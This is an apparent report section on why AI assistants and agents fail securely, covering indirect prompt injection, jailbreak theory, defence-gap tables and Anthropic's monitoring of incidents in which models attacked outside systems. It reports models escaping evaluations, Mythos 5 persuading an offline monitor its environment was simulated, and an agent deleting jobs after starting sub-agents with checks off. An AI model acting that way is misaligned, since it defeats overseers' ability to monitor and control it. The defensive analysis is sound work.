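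Security analysts face a related task when they reconstruct an attack from network traffic, memory and files. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 25 incidents with 229 questions, and on 135 alerts that might or might not be genuine. The standard was the work of a junior analyst. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement. Both date from 2025 and have since had several successors. The benchmark also assumes that all the evidence is intact, and its questions are about what an attacker did, which is only the first step in finding out why a defence failed.

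Jajodia and colleagues rewrote many of the questions because the originals gave away part of the answer. For example, they changed a question about which address had carried out a port scan to one about whether there was any sign of a scan. Assessors who use a model to read transcripts need the same care, because asking "Which line of the email caused the leak?" presupposes that the email caused it.

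Software that reads transcripts can also accept a model's excuses. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs largely accepted Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated. Assessors can reduce this risk by having the software read the actions and tool outputs first, without the model's reasoning. They can then test the suspected step it identifies by correcting that step in the transcript and resampling from there to see whether the harm still occurs.

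## Causes that recur across AI systems

An experiment that confirms a cause in one system doesn't show whether other companies' products share it. Evidence on that comes from red teams that test many products, researchers who try the same attack on competing tools, and public vulnerability records. Together, these sources point to five recurring causes. Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest, because products that contain the same faulty file clearly share a flaw, whereas products with the same symptom may not.

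### Instructions and data in one stream

Hidden text in an email, an invitation, a document or a web page (F1 to F4) can take control of a language model because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and produces. The scaffold can label which part came from the developer, the user or a web page, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to give the developer's lines priority, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

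The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when discussion centred on users who typed hostile instructions themselves. A year later, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker with no access to the system can plant instructions in material that the model will later retrieve. They demonstrated this attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and named it indirect prompt injection. F1 to F4 are all indirect prompt injections.

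Security engineers often compare the problem with SQL injection, a flaw in websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a command into the name field can get the database to run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or scan for attacks, but all of these add a distinction that the technology lacks. He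 thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured, and advises companies not to use language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This account fits the office assistant's uneven results. A site without parameterised queries usually fails every time an attacker sends the right entry, but a model with a learned tendency to favour some lines over others fails only some of the time. How often it fails can depend on the wording, the position of the text and the surrounding text. It is therefore unsurprising that the attack succeeded 14 times in 20 with the email and 2 times in 20 with the invitation, though these results do not show which of those differences was responsible.

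Red teams have reported indirect prompt injection for years. At a security conference in August 2024, NVIDIA's Richard Harang named it and insecure plugins as two of the biggest problems with language models, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team had used indirect prompt injection in a variety of operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which covers twelve months of attacks on deployed agents, reports that injection through outside content was still the most reliable way to compromise them. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which one successful injection plants an instruction in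 the agent's permanent memory and later sessions retrieve it.

Microsoft published no success rates, so its account does not show whether the attack has become harder. Predictions about the problem also differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues expected prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, an old memory flaw that engineers never eliminated but now largely keep in check. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, as flaws that engineers can fix by enforcing a separation between data and instructions. On his view the analogy fails because prompt injection cannot be fixed that way. The 2026 findings support him so far. Engineers can contain this cause in current models but cannot remove it.

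### Tools that act with the service's authority

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory to keep usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of a file in the same directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it worked for two parties with different rights and had no way to distinguish whose rights it was using.

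The code tool in F9 is such a deputy, because it uses the service's credentials to run an employee's code. F8 may have the same cause. NVIDIA's red team commonly finds this failure in assistants that search a company's documents and put the results in the prompt, and it has seen it arise in several ways:

- Somebody set the permissions wrongly in the original document system, and the search index copied the mistake.
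- The index reads the documents with a credential that can see more than any one user should.
- A change of permission takes time to reach the index, and until then the old access remains.

Each of these causes would produce the symptom in F8 and needs its own repair. Assessors can easily tell them apart. If the employee can also open the file in the original system, the permissions there are wrong. If not, the testers can withdraw access to a test file and repeat the search every hour. The likely cause is a delay if the file eventually disappears from the results, and the credential if it never does.

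The model does nothing wrong in F8 or F9, and engineers can remove the cause with an ordinary check of the user's own rights at every call. This check would not prevent F1, because the user was entitled to read the contract and send email, so the attacker used the user's authority instead of the service's. David C makes this distinction when he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike classical deputies, which engineers can fix. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. An assistant that followed this rule could not open the contract while reading a stranger's email, but it also could not do much of the work that people want from an assistant.

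Systems with several agents can also fail when one agent trusts another's claims without checking them. In these systems, an orchestrator agent assigns tasks to the others. If an attacker takes over one of those agents, the compromised agent can claim a false identity or greater permissions, and an orchestrator that does not verify the claim will act on it. Microsoft added this problem to its taxonomy in 2026 and recommends cryptographic proof of identity. It did not list the problem among the patterns its testers saw most consistently, so it is unclear how common the problem is in deployed systems.

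### Model output that nobody checks

Developers tend to treat a model's answer as output from their own program, even though anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence what it writes. This becomes a security problem when other software displays the answer, fetches something it mentions or runs it as code.

In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team named its three most significant findings from dozens of AI applications. One was weak permissions on document stores. The other two were failures to check output: software that ran model-written code without isolating it, and chat windows that displayed links and images from the model's answers. The red team was still finding the problem with links and images more than two years after the security researcher Johann Rehberger described it publicly in mid-2023.

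This cause accounts for F5 and F6, and a company can largely remove it in both. If the user's screen loads images only from an approved list of sites, an attacker's server receives nothing. NVIDIA suggests showing users the full address of a link before they follow it, but this would not help with F6, because the chat program fetches a preview before anybody clicks. The approved list therefore has to apply to that program too.

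Code is harder to handle safely because some products exist to run it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* examines PandasAI, an open-source library that turns a question about data into Python code and runs it. The library filtered out dangerous operations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports a problem |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers |
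| July 2024 | The maintainers release mitigations for NVIDIA's demonstration |
| 20 November 2024 | The maintainers confirm that these work |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends a new demonstration that gets past them |
| February 2025 | The flaw receives a CVE number |

Each repair closed a known route but left the root cause, since untrusted code still ran inside the application. The maintainers later added a second model to judge whether code is safe, and an optional extension that runs the code in a container, an isolated environment. NVIDIA considers the model-based check open to bypass and isolation the only reliable boundary. The company recommends its own toolkit in the same article, but the history of failed filters independently supports its argument. Isolation limits what untrusted code can reach but doesn't stop it from running, and its protection depends on how the container is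 set up. For example, running the office assistant's code tool in a container that held the service's credentials would leave F9 as serious as before.

Unchecked output also weakens human approval. Microsoft's testers got past approval steps more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. Some wore reviewers down with requests, and some split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Others took advantage of agents writing their own descriptions of proposed actions, which lets a compromised agent describe a harmful action as routine. Microsoft recommends generating the description from the actual tool call. An approval step for F7 would therefore need to show the real recipient and attachment.

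### Insecure code and defaults that spread

The clearest evidence of a shared cause comes from inference servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it. The security vendor Oligo Security found nearly the same flaw in several of them. The servers received Python objects through a convenient function in the ZeroMQ messaging library. That function uses pickle, a Python storage format that can run code while it loads an object. The servers did not check who sent the objects, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine.

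Oligo Security named the pattern ShadowMQ and traced part of it to code copied between projects. The vulnerable file in the SGLang server begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, another server. Modular's Max Server borrowed from both.

Oligo Security's account of the flaw does not establish that it began in Meta's Llama framework, where The Hacker News (2025) placed the root cause. Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, but the copying it documents starts with vLLM, and it gives no origin for NVIDIA's version. Some teams may have made the mistake independently, since the function is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it. Repairing a copied flaw requires finding the copies, while a warning or a safer default would protect future projects from making the mistake on their own.

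| Project | State of the repair when the findings appeared in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a format that cannot run code |
| vLLM | Made a safe engine the default in place of the vulnerable one |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another format |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
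| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None |

Each project can remove the flaw in about an afternoon, but removing it everywhere is harder because a pasted file does not update when the original does, and tools that look for vulnerable packages by name and version will miss the copy. It is also unclear how many vulnerable servers are exposed. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers, but that figure includes everything that uses ZeroMQ, not only servers with the flaw.

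Products can share a design without sharing any code. Over six months in 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, 24 of which received CVE numbers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. Marzouk told the outlet that several "universal attack chains" worked against every tool he had tested. Shared code might explain part of this, since Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro all derive from Microsoft's editor VS Code, but Zed does not, and Junie comes from JetBrains, which makes its own editors. The shared assumption that existing editor features were safe explains more. They were safe enough while a person operated them, but became dangerous once an agent that reads outside text could operate them too. Because the attacks rely on prompt injection, this case also belongs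 partly to the first cause.

In 2026, researchers at OX Security reported that a default in the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let attackers run code on systems with a vulnerable implementation. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the usual standard for connecting a model to outside tools. The flaw was in Anthropic's official development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX estimated that it affected more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

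There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's answer. Software that connects models to tools has to be able to start programs, and only the developer of each product knows which programs it should start. On that view, a product that lets a stranger choose the program has a flaw of its own, and a tighter protocol would break products that use the feature properly. The counterargument is that a default in four official kits requires thousands of developers to remember the same precaution, and some will forget. David C recalls that SQL injection became rare partly because of better defaults, after a decade when each website had to protect itself. OX's figures do not settle the matter, because downloads include repeated installations and "up to 200,000" is an upper limit on servers that might be affected, not a count of those that attackers could enter.

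Software related to MCP has many other weaknesses, and Microsoft counts 99 CVEs published for it in 2025. Microsoft also describes a kind of supply chain attack that needs no malicious code. Agents read plain-language descriptions of their tools, often fetched from public registries, and an attacker who alters a description can change what the agent does. Microsoft advises companies to treat these descriptions as code and pin the version they use.

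None of the office assistant's twelve findings is clearly the result of copying. F9 may be, if the developers started from a sample project that used the service's credentials for simplicity and never changed that part. The test results would look the same either way, so only the code's history would show whether this happened.

### Refusal training that covers too little

In F10 to F12, the user asks for something the assistant should refuse and gets it by changing the form of the request, with no outsider involved. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this jailbreaking (inducing a model to violate its safety policies) and distinguish it from prompt injection.

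*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposes an influential explanation of why safety training fails, based on two causes. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, but also to refuse some requests, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization". A model learns languages, styles and encodings from an enormous body of text, but its refusal training covers a much smaller range, so it can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

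Wei and co-authors then used the two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, and the best of these outperformed existing jailbreaks. The theory had therefore predicted failures that nobody had yet seen. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms needed to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

F10, the request in another language, looks like mismatched generalisation. F11 could be either, because a story gives the model a reason to stay in character and may also be a form that its training covered poorly. F12 fits neither well, since each of its messages may look harmless on its own.

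In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the versions from before that training, and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. The models had largely learned to open with a refusal. If an answer began some other way, the training did little to prevent harmful content later in it. This would explain why such different attacks succeed, since each only has to change the opening.

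They also tested the explanation by training a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. The resulting model resisted several kinds of attack better. This experiment is close to the removal test for a suspected cause. The experiments used small open models that are now old, so they do not show how shallow the training of current models is.

The experience of Microsoft's red team supports parts of the 2023 account. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused illegal requests written as text but often complied when testers put the same kind of request in an image, as mismatched generalisation predicts. They also note that larger models can be vulnerable to attacks written in encodings that smaller models do not understand. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may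 have made them easier to jailbreak. That would be an example of competing objectives.

Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A gap in training therefore does not always cause a gap in behaviour. All three languages are widely used online, and the study leaves open whether the result holds for languages with less text. An assessor with a finding like F10 should try to reproduce it in several languages before calling it a general weakness.

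Anthropic's replays of its internal research model also suggest that opening words can steer much of what follows. When researchers wrote the first line of the model's reasoning, that line could determine whether the model backed off. However, the replays involved a decision in the middle of a long task, not a refusal.

Developers can reduce this cause but not eliminate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. This does not mean that attackers can easily find such a prompt. For Phi-3, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. The aim was to make a successful attack take more resources than it was worth, and in early 2025 attacking most models still took few resources.

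### Where the fault lies

Of the five causes, confusing instructions with data and refusing too narrowly are weaknesses of the model. The others are in the software around it. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, April 2026) gives some idea of the balance in open-source software. The study covers 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of flaws in software packages) from January 2025 to January 2026, all of which mention components related to language models.

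The advisories covered 99 types of weakness from the CWE list. Code injection, in which a program runs outside input as code, was the most frequent, but it appeared in only 24 advisories, about one in twelve. Command injection and the unsafe loading of data, the weakness behind ShadowMQ, followed with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no implementation weakness specific to language models.

Two people then independently labelled 100 of the advisories again, using ten risk categories for language model applications from the security non-profit OWASP. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.76. An advisory could receive more than one label, and eight of the ten categories occurred.

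| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 | Closest of the five causes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Copied code and defaults |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission) | 20 | Tools with the service's authority |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Instructions and data in one stream |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 | Several |
| Unlimited use of resources | 17 | None |
| Improper handling of output | 12 | Unchecked output |
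| Poisoned data or models | 7 | None |
| Flaws in stored text representations | 1 | None |

The combinations are more informative than the totals. Of the 12 advisories about improper handling of output, 10 also involved prompt injection, and 7 of those 10 involved excessive agency as well. In those seven, hostile text could reach the model, the software did not check the model's output, and a component with too much power acted on it. An advisory like this might be correctly labeled as command injection in CWE, a flaw already known in 2005, but attackers now reach that flaw by a new route, through the model.

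This supports the view that much of the fault lies in how developers connect the parts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue the same from their survey of the research. In their example, text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. So although a company cannot make the model immune to injection, it can check the output and reduce the permissions, and either might have stopped those seven.

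The study is weaker evidence that models themselves are rarely at fault. People file an advisory when a package has a flaw its maintainers can fix. A model that writes a phishing email when the request is framed as a story has no package version to update, so F10 to F12 would never appear in the data. F8 would also be missing if the error was in one company's settings. The CWE list has few labels specific to AI, so a new kind of weakness is less likely to appear under its own name. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only disclosed flaws from one source.

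The ranking is not very stable either. In the sample of 100, command injection came first with 11 cases and code injection had only 8. "Supply chain" leads the OWASP labels partly because it is broad, and the 44 advisories with that label involved a wide range of underlying weaknesses.

The data show that ordinary code review would catch many of the flaws in AI software, and that maintainers can repair them. About four in five of the advisories had a fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them. No comparable figure exists for flaws that become reachable only through a model, because GitHub's records have no field for a model's involvement. The team had to find the advisories by keyword and sort the 133 affected packages by hand, and 35 of the 295 advisories concerned software whose main function was unrelated to language models.

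## Finding the gaps in a system's defences

Engineers cannot make current models immune to prompt injection, so a company that uses an office assistant has to expect the assistant to sometimes obey a stranger's email. Whether this causes harm depends on the other controls. In F1 the mail filter raised no alert, nobody had to approve the outgoing message, and the contract left the company. A defence layer is any control that should prevent, detect or limit a failure. A defence gap is a route to harm where a layer is missing, does not apply, does not work or has not been tested.

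### Swiss cheese and barrier analysis

In psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in successive defences line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are the mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which result from decisions by designers and managers and can go unnoticed for years. In F1, the closest thing to an active failure is the assistant's call to the email tool. The missing approval step is a latent condition that arose because the product manager wanted to spare users constant prompts.

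Reason added that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. This is especially true of AI systems, where a new model version or a reworded system prompt can change which attacks get through. But Reason's model gives little help in finding the holes, because it does not define what a hole is. Shappell and Wiegmann developed HFACS partly to define them.

Barrier analysis is easier to apply. It grew out of the work of William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the US government's road safety agency. He treated an injury as energy reaching a person and looked for ways to block it. The investigator names a hazard, a target it could harm and the barriers that should keep them apart, then asks how each barrier performed, why it failed and what difference that made. For F1, the hazard is the attacker's instruction, the target is the contract, and the barriers are the filter, the model's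 training and the missing approval step.

Assessors can do this for every route they can think of, including those on which nothing has happened yet, whereas an accident investigator does it only for the route the accident took.

### Marking every route and layer

The result is a table with routes to harm down the side and defence layers across the top. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the routes. Each one runs from a source, such as an outsider's email, to a loss, such as a contract in the wrong hands. Findings supply some of them, and diagrams of how data moves through the system supply others. A few should involve no attacker.
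2. List the layers, including any that people mention in interviews but nobody can find in the configuration.
3. Mark each cell. A layer is *absent* if the system has no such control, and *does not cover* the route if the control exists elsewhere. On a route that it covers, it *fails*, *works* or is *untested*.
4. Record the evidence for each mark, with the number of attempts, the date and the versions.

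For the office assistant, suppose the company also has an alert for bulk downloads, and the testers put the invitation for F2 straight into the calendar, so it never passed through the mail filter. The numbers are counts of runs in which the assistant did what it should not have.

| Route | Mail filter | Model's training | Check of the user's rights | Check on outgoing data | Bulk-download alert |
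|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email (F1) | Fails | Fails (14 of 20) | Does not cover | Absent | Does not cover |
| Hidden instructions in an invitation (F2) | Untested | Fails (2 of 20) | Does not cover | Absent | Does not cover |
| Search returns confidential files (F8) | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover, or fails | Absent | Untested |
| Code reads company storage (F9) | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover | Absent | Untested |
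| Plain request for a phishing email | Does not cover | Works (0 of 20) | Does not cover | Absent | Does not cover |
| The same request as a story (F11) | Does not cover | Fails (12 of 20) | Does not cover | Absent | Does not cover |
| Contract sent to the wrong customer by mistake | Does not cover | Untested | Does not cover | Absent | Does not cover |

Only one of the 35 cells is marked as working, although the company could truthfully tell a customer that four controls protect the assistant. Even that mark is provisional, because if the model had a true failure rate of 14 per cent, testers would still see 20 refusals in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

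A row with no working cell is an open route, and a row with only one working cell depends entirely on that layer. A column that is absent in every row points to a missing layer. Here, that layer is the check on outgoing data, which F5 to F7 also lacked.

The marks also point to different repairs. In F9, the code tool bypasses the existing check of the user's rights, so engineers have to extend the check to cover that tool. F8 has two marks because the testers do not yet know whether the search bypasses the check or applies it to an outdated list of rights.

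When testers fill in the untested cells, an early layer can stop an attack before it reaches the later ones. If the mail filter had stopped the email in F1, the testers would have learned nothing about how the model handles it. They need to switch the filter off, or give the model the email directly, and then test the filter separately on the same email.

Detection layers need a further check, because logs only help with detection if somebody reads them. In a letter about Anthropic's incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Assessors could ask the same questions about every log in the table.

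### Why the miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the company adds layers until three cover the email route, and each misses one attack in ten. If the misses were independent, all three layers would miss the same attack only once in a thousand attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the layers may share weaknesses. A filter and a model that were both trained mainly on English text could miss the same attack in another language. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail for the same reason.

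Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple way to estimate the effect in 1975, for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. His beta-factor model splits each layer's misses into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that defeats all the layers together, and the rest are independent. If each of *n* layers misses with probability *q*, the chance that all of them miss is approximately:

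βq + ((1 − β)q)^*n*

If three layers each have a miss rate of 10 per cent and a fifth of the misses are shared, the combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³, or about 2.05 per cent. This is about twenty times the 0.1 per cent rate for independent layers.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three layers miss | All four miss, if the company adds another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
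| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |

Even a shared fraction of 1 per cent doubles the risk. When the shared fraction is 20 per cent, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely lowers the rate, whereas halving the shared fraction would lower the rate for three layers to about 1.07 per cent. A company in that position should spend its money on a layer that works differently from the others. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also concluded that controls need to be independent of one another.

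Testers can estimate β by sending the same attacks to each layer separately. If three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their misses are independent, all three should miss about one attack in common. Twenty joint misses would suggest that about a fifth of each layer's misses have a common cause. Reading those twenty attacks is the quickest way to find the cause.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, although it could just as well defeat only two of the three. It also describes a fixed collection of attacks, while a real attacker looks for the ones that work. Someone who finds an email in the shared 2 per cent can send it to every company that uses the same product. The calculation is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often attackers will succeed.

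### Anthropic's layers against its own incidents

Anthropic tested several of its layers of defence on the transcripts of three of its four incidents in which models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had run without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such evaluations, so the test shows what the layers would have done if they had been on.

- The *blocking monitors* are new and watch for attempts to escape a test environment while a run is in progress.
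- The *cyber classifiers* ship with released models such as Claude Fable 5 and end a session if they flag a single turn.
- *Auto mode*, a feature of the programming tool Claude Code, judges each proposed action before it runs and denies the dangerous ones.
- The *offline monitor* is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, so it can detect an attack but cannot stop one.

| Layer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
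|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitors | Reliably caught | Reliably caught | Reliably caught |
| Cyber classifiers, shown only the actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged |

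On these figures, the classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two. The blocking monitors did best, but the assessment gives no rate for "reliably". Anthropic built them recently to catch this kind of escape, so known incidents are an easier test than new ones would be.

The cyber classifiers' result means less than it appears to, because they flagged each task within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing instructions that described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many actions from before the models had reached the internet, so they would have stopped the evaluation along with the incident. Anthropic does not use them in cyber evaluations because they flag so much, so the classifier column of a gap table should say "does not cover" for the route "a model escapes from a cyber evaluation". The test is better evidence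 about ordinary customers, who have the classifiers in place and would find it hard to get such an attack past them.

A denial rate is not the same as the chance of stopping an attack, because an agent can try something else after a denial. When auto mode denies an action, it also shows the agent the reason. In a small number of resampled runs, Mythos 5 often responded by trying similar actions, which auto mode also denied. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and kept gathering information.

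Auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, this would happen after about 7 actions on average at Mythos 5's denial rate, and after about 3,100 at the internal research model's. Real denials probably cluster, so auto mode would ask sooner, but the difference is still very large. Anthropic thinks the internal model's low rate may reflect auto mode's instructions, which tell it not to block intended exercises of this type. If so, the gap was in the instructions auto mode followed.

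The offline monitor missed the worst of the three incidents because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions instead of 1 per cent.

This is a common-cause failure. The model's own restraint and the monitor should have been separate layers of defence, but the same faulty argument defeated both. A second monitor that reads the reasoning would probably fail for the same reason.

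Hiding the reasoning from the monitor can also make it miss incidents. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged only what the model wrote about the harm it had done, and none of the tool calls or results. It would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about it. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic has added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and plans to make the monitor harder to mislead.

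Another reason not to rely on written reasoning alone is that training can distort it. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes every monitor that reads it less useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimates of how often this could have happened by accident. The reasoning was exposed during reward calculation in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

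### Layers that cover only part of the traffic

A monitor also has to see the traffic. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, and a security blog post, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the coverage rates. One monitor reads all the reasoned output from common agent scaffolds. Another reads prompts as well as output, but covers only 25 per cent of the important tool calls from common coding scaffolds, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02 per cent of the rest. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

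Low coverage and a low flag rate make each other worse. If a monitor reads a random 0.2 per cent of individual actions and flags 1 per cent of what it reads, the chance of at least one flag in a run of 1,881 actions, the length of the Mythos 5 incident, is about 4 per cent. If it flags 50 per cent, the chance is about 85 per cent. But if the company samples 0.2 per cent of whole runs instead, the chance cannot exceed 0.2 per cent, however good the monitor is. The calculation treats the flags as independent, which they probably are not, but a coverage rate still means little unless the company also states whether it samples actions or whole runs.

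Sometimes monitoring does not cover an activity at all. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and outdated instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

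The largest gap described in the August report concerns the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's figures. From May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

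The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the failure produced no alerts. The remaining layer of defence was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic left to outside vendors. The report concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although it depends on how well Sonnet 5 flagged misuse.

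A gap table would have shown the biological classifiers as sound on every route that Anthropic had listed, but it would have had no row for the contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, the company's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

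To look for such rows, assessors can start from the model instead of the threats and list every path by which anyone can send it a message: the public product, the programming interface, contractors' platforms, internal tools and test environments. They can then test each path with a harmless message that should trigger the classifier, and check that the classifier blocks it and that an entry appears in the log. Repeating this every week would have exposed the setting within days.

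### Gaps in the tests themselves

A set of tests can also have gaps. Kumar and colleagues used their Agent Incident Registry to audit InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that measures how well agents resist prompt injection. The registry sorts incidents into twelve categories by attack surface, the part of a system directly involved. InjecAgent's cases fall into three of these categories.

| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases | Share |
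|---|---|---|
| Assistants for businesses | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine, including memory stores, plugins, MCP servers and systems of several agents | 0 | 0% |

The total also exaggerates the variety of the tests. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to produce 1,054 cases. An agent that resists one of the attacks may well resist it in all 17 settings, so the cases provide far fewer than 1,054 independent pieces of evidence.

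Every case places an attacker's instruction in the result of a tool call, but the registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker. In 82 of them the agent itself acted, and 77 of those caused actual harm. They include destructive commands and publishing something nobody had asked the agent to publish. Two other well-known benchmarks would not cover these failures either. AgentDojo's 629 security cases are also attacks, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from its user.

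The figure of three surfaces out of twelve depends on Kumar and colleagues' judgement about which deployed products InjecAgent's tools most resemble. Strictly, InjecAgent would count as one surface, because it runs on generic test software. It is reasonable for a prompt injection benchmark to test only prompt injection, but a good score is not evidence about the routes it leaves out. The registry's counts don't show which missing tests matter most, because they reflect what people chose to publish.

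Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures without an attacker by varying the workload, system state, permissions and error recovery, using no hostile text. For the office assistant, testers could give two customers nearly identical names and ask it to send one of them a contract. They could also withdraw access to a file halfway through a task, or make the email tool report an error after it has sent a message and see whether the assistant sends it again. The test with similar names would fill the untested cell in the last row of the gap table.

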